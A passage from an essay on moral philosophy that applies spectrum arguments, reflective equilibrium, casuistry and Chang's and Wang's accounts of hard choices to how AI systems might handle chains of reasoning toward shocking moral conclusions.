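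If a chain's conclusion conflicts with a direct comparison of its first and last items, something is wrong, but the conflict doesn't reveal which step is mistaken or whether the problem is the assumption of transitivity. People may also notice the conflict late, because they have no firm view about the comparisons in the middle of the series. If a chain runs through many conversations or many generations of models, there may be no obvious first item to go back to.

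The check also assumes that the judgement about the endpoint deserves more trust than the steps leading to it. Parfit assumed this about the repugnant conclusion, but Huemer thinks the intuition against that conclusion is the mistake. When even philosophers who have studied an endpoint for decades disagree about it, a developer learns from the check only that the question is disputed.

### Shocking conclusions that were right

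Endpoint judgements can be confident and badly wrong. In 1792, Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. Thomas Taylor, a translator of Plato, answered the same year with a satire called *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He argued that her reasoning would give rights to animals too, which he considered absurd, so it must be unsound. This was an endpoint check, and it gave the wrong answer about women. Many people now think he was wrong about animals too.

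A system that rejected every conclusion most people find shocking would preserve the mistakes most people share. Dale and Saad (2024) warn in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

Some of the arguments that exposed such mistakes even relied on gradual change. In a private note from the 1850s, Abraham Lincoln considered the claim that a man with lighter skin may enslave a man with darker skin. He replied that by this rule the slaveholder must become the slave of the first man he meets with fairer skin than his own.

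Lincoln's argument works because skin colour has nothing to do with who may own whom, so a large difference in colour matters no more than a small one. In the pain series, everyone agrees that intensity matters, and the small reductions in it add up. So when a chain of reasoning reaches a shocking conclusion, we can ask whether the differences between its steps are irrelevant or each matter a little and add up. The answer depends on moral views that people may dispute, as defenders of slavery did when they denied that colour was irrelevant. But people can argue about whether a difference matters without relying on the chain.

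We can also ask where our confidence in an endpoint judgement comes from. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that he was given a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief might still be true, but he no longer has any justification for it. A slaveholder's certainty that slavery is permissible is suspect for a similar reason, because he profits from slavery and would probably feel certain either way. Nobody profits from the judgement that torture is worse than a hangnail, though Huemer would trace that judgement to our trouble with large numbers.

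### Revising everything together

The American philosopher John Rawls described a method, reflective equilibrium, in which both the steps of an argument and its endpoints are open to revision. We start with our considered judgements, look for principles that fit and explain them, and revise both until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls counted a judgement as considered only if the person making it is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose from the answer, as the slaveholder does.

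In the narrow version of the method, we look for principles that match our initial judgements with only minor changes. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, we also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology. Any judgement may change, and Rawls regarded even his firmest convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points".

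Reflective equilibrium doesn't presuppose any particular response to the spectrum argument, so it is fair but may not settle the matter. Someone who accepts the 25 step judgements, the endpoint judgement and transitivity has 27 beliefs that can't all be true, and can restore consistency by giving up any one of them. Huemer gives up the endpoint judgement and Rachels gives up transitivity. Giving up a step judgement instead means drawing a line between two neighbouring cases, and there are 25 places to draw it.

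People may choose differently because they want different things from a moral theory. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes an earlier computer model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun that scores a position on how well its theory accounts for the person's commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how close the person has stayed to their initial commitments. Someone who cared most about having a systematic theory would probably end up near Huemer, while someone who cared most about staying close to their initial commitments might accept an awkward line.

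Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a simulation in which each agent works alone through cases, one at a time. When its principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit. Every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the agents tended to reach different ones, and could do so even when they shared initial principles or intuitions. Because their modelling choices favoured agreement, the researchers expect real people who reflect alone to agree no more than the agents did, though talking to each other may help.

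If the simulation is a good guide, two copies of an AI system could start from the same clear cases, reason carefully, and still disagree about contested ones because they resolved an early conflict differently. The wide version carries another risk, because if every conviction is open to revision, a user with a persuasive enough chain of reasoning might lead the system to give up its judgement about torture. Developers could prevent this by fixing some judgements in advance, but the system could then never correct those judgements if they were mistaken, as some moral judgements were in 1792.

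### Reasoning from paradigm cases

An older method, casuistry, is to reason from cases without general theories. It flourished among Catholic theologians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked in the 1970s with an American commission on the ethics of medical research, whose members often agreed about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them.

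A casuist starts with a paradigm, a case with a clear verdict, and moves on to cases that differ from it in more and more circumstances. The casuist judges each new case by its similarity to the paradigm, and the verdict becomes less certain as the similarity decreases. A system that worked this way would judge M by comparing it with the clear cases, rather than treating its verdict on L as a new paradigm. Its confidence would be low near the middle of the pain series. This fits well with the view that "better" is vague and that each step is only nearly true.

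A developer could imitate the method by adding up a system's doubts about the steps and requiring it to re-examine the clear cases whenever the total passed 20%. With 4% doubt per step, as in the example with 25 places to draw the line, this would happen at the sixth step. But with only 0.1% doubt per step, the total after 25 steps is at most 2.5%, so the system would never re-examine the clear cases. People who find the steps obvious would probably give numbers that low, and there are no known correct answers to show them that they are overconfident.

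The history of casuistry includes a chain of reasoning that went wrong. Theologians agreed that a man may kill an attacker to save his own life. Some extended this to defending property and then honour, and concluded that a gentleman may kill to avoid the disgrace of a slap in the face. The mathematician Blaise Pascal ridiculed such conclusions in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), and Pope Innocent XI condemned this one in 1679.

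Casuists knew that verdicts far from the clear cases were uncertain, but many also accepted probabilism, a doctrine that allowed people to act on an opinion with respectable support even if the opposite opinion had more. Similarly, lowering a system's confidence in such verdicts gives no protection if the system may still act on them.

### Handing hard choices to people

Chang thinks machines should be able to recognize parity. Her example in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, is the choice between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher. She argues in *Human in the Loop!* that current technology doesn't allow for such hard choices. If machines are to share our values and make choices for us, she thinks they should face hard choices too, and when they do, they should stop and wait for a person.

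In February 2025, Chang told an Oxford audience that AI design contains two fundamental mistakes about human values (Cheng, *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*). She now leads a project to develop the idea with a British government grant for AI safety (Oxford Faculty of Law, *The Parity Model*).

The proposal assumes that some options are on a par. To stop a spectrum argument, the machine would also have to detect parity between neighbouring options, and it is unclear how it could. In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Chang describes the typical hard case as a comparison of things that are very different in kind but about equally valuable overall, and she sets aside comparisons of nearly identical things. She says vagueness is most plausible when we have to draw a line among very similar things, as when someone adds perfume to a foul smell drop by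 drop and we have to say when it stops being disgusting. A machine that relied on this description might stop at a comparison of torture with moderate pain, but it would accept each small step. That result is hard to reconcile with her view that some neighbours in Parfit's series are on a par.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests another way to detect hard choices and argues that systems designed to find the best option can't recognize them. One standard method keeps every option that no other option beats in all respects. But it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since the cake is tastier, even though the choice between them is easy. Measuring how unsure a system is doesn't help either, because the system may be unsure for lack of information or because the options are equally good.

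Wang's tentative solution borrows from Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings. A system would contain several scoring models that weigh the objectives slightly differently, and would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher. If the models ranked the options differently, the system would treat the choice as hard.

Suppose that ten models score the cases in the pain series. Each scores a hangnail as better than torture, so its scores must reverse the usual judgement at some step. Suppose also that each model's scores do so at exactly one of the ten steps between H and R, and that this step is different for each model.

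| Comparison | Models that prefer the earlier item | System's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours from A to H | 10 of 10 | earlier item is better |
| Neighbours from H to R | 9 of 10 | hard choice |
| Neighbours from R to Z | 10 of 10 | earlier item is better |
| A and Z | 0 of 10 | Z is better |

This system can't follow a chain of approved steps to a conclusion that its models reject, because if all ten models agreed on every step, each model's own ranking would also put the first item above the last. But the system treats G and H as an easy choice and H and I as a hard one only because of the particular models the developers used. If the developers had fitted all ten models to the step judgements alone, the models would agree on every step, and the system would prefer the torture.

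Asking a person can also undo the protection. If the system stops at H and I and asks which is better, about 95% of people will probably choose H, as Temkin's audiences did. The same will happen at the other nine hard choices, and if the system adopts these answers, it will complete the chain again, so the person needs to see A and Z as well.

Even then, Chang would allow some drift. Someone can make a series of hard choices and end up worse off, like the writer who becomes a doctor and then a slightly less successful writer. Chang thinks this need not be a mistake, because hard choices leave us free to change direction in life, even if we sometimes lose something by it. She adds that we can commit ourselves to an option, which gives us a new reason to choose it and may rule out later changes. This is an attractive view of how people choose careers, but someone who delegates a decision to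 a machine might reasonably want the machine to avoid such losses.

### Declining to answer

A system could also say that it is unsure, or give no verdict. This makes sense whether the comparison has no settled answer or has one that nobody knows, so people can recommend it without agreeing on how to solve the paradox. When a student asks whether the repugnant conclusion is true, setting out the main arguments and admitting doubt has little downside and may be the best answer.

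If a system withholds its verdict when a decision is due, something else will settle the matter, such as a default rule, a coin toss or whoever acts first. In the 1850s, a judge who declined to rule on a slave's claim to freedom would have left him a slave. Wang points out that a driverless car may face many hard choices on a single journey, and that handing each one to the passenger would be dangerous. A system that withholds its verdict too often is also of little use.

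One way to reduce these drawbacks is to settle the hard trade-off before any particular decision is due. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the journey takes longer and can damage the organ. The researchers used records of American patients to simulate hundreds of possible rules, and compared the number of deaths, the differences between regions and the distances travelled. They identified the rules that no other rule improved on in every respect, and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, an algorithm can rank the patients as soon as a liver becomes available.

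The policymakers can see the whole range of outcomes when they choose, which someone judging one small step can't. But they could still go wrong if they revised the rule a little every year. They would have to compare each new version with the original as well as with last year's, to avoid arriving by small steps at a rule they would never have accepted at the start.
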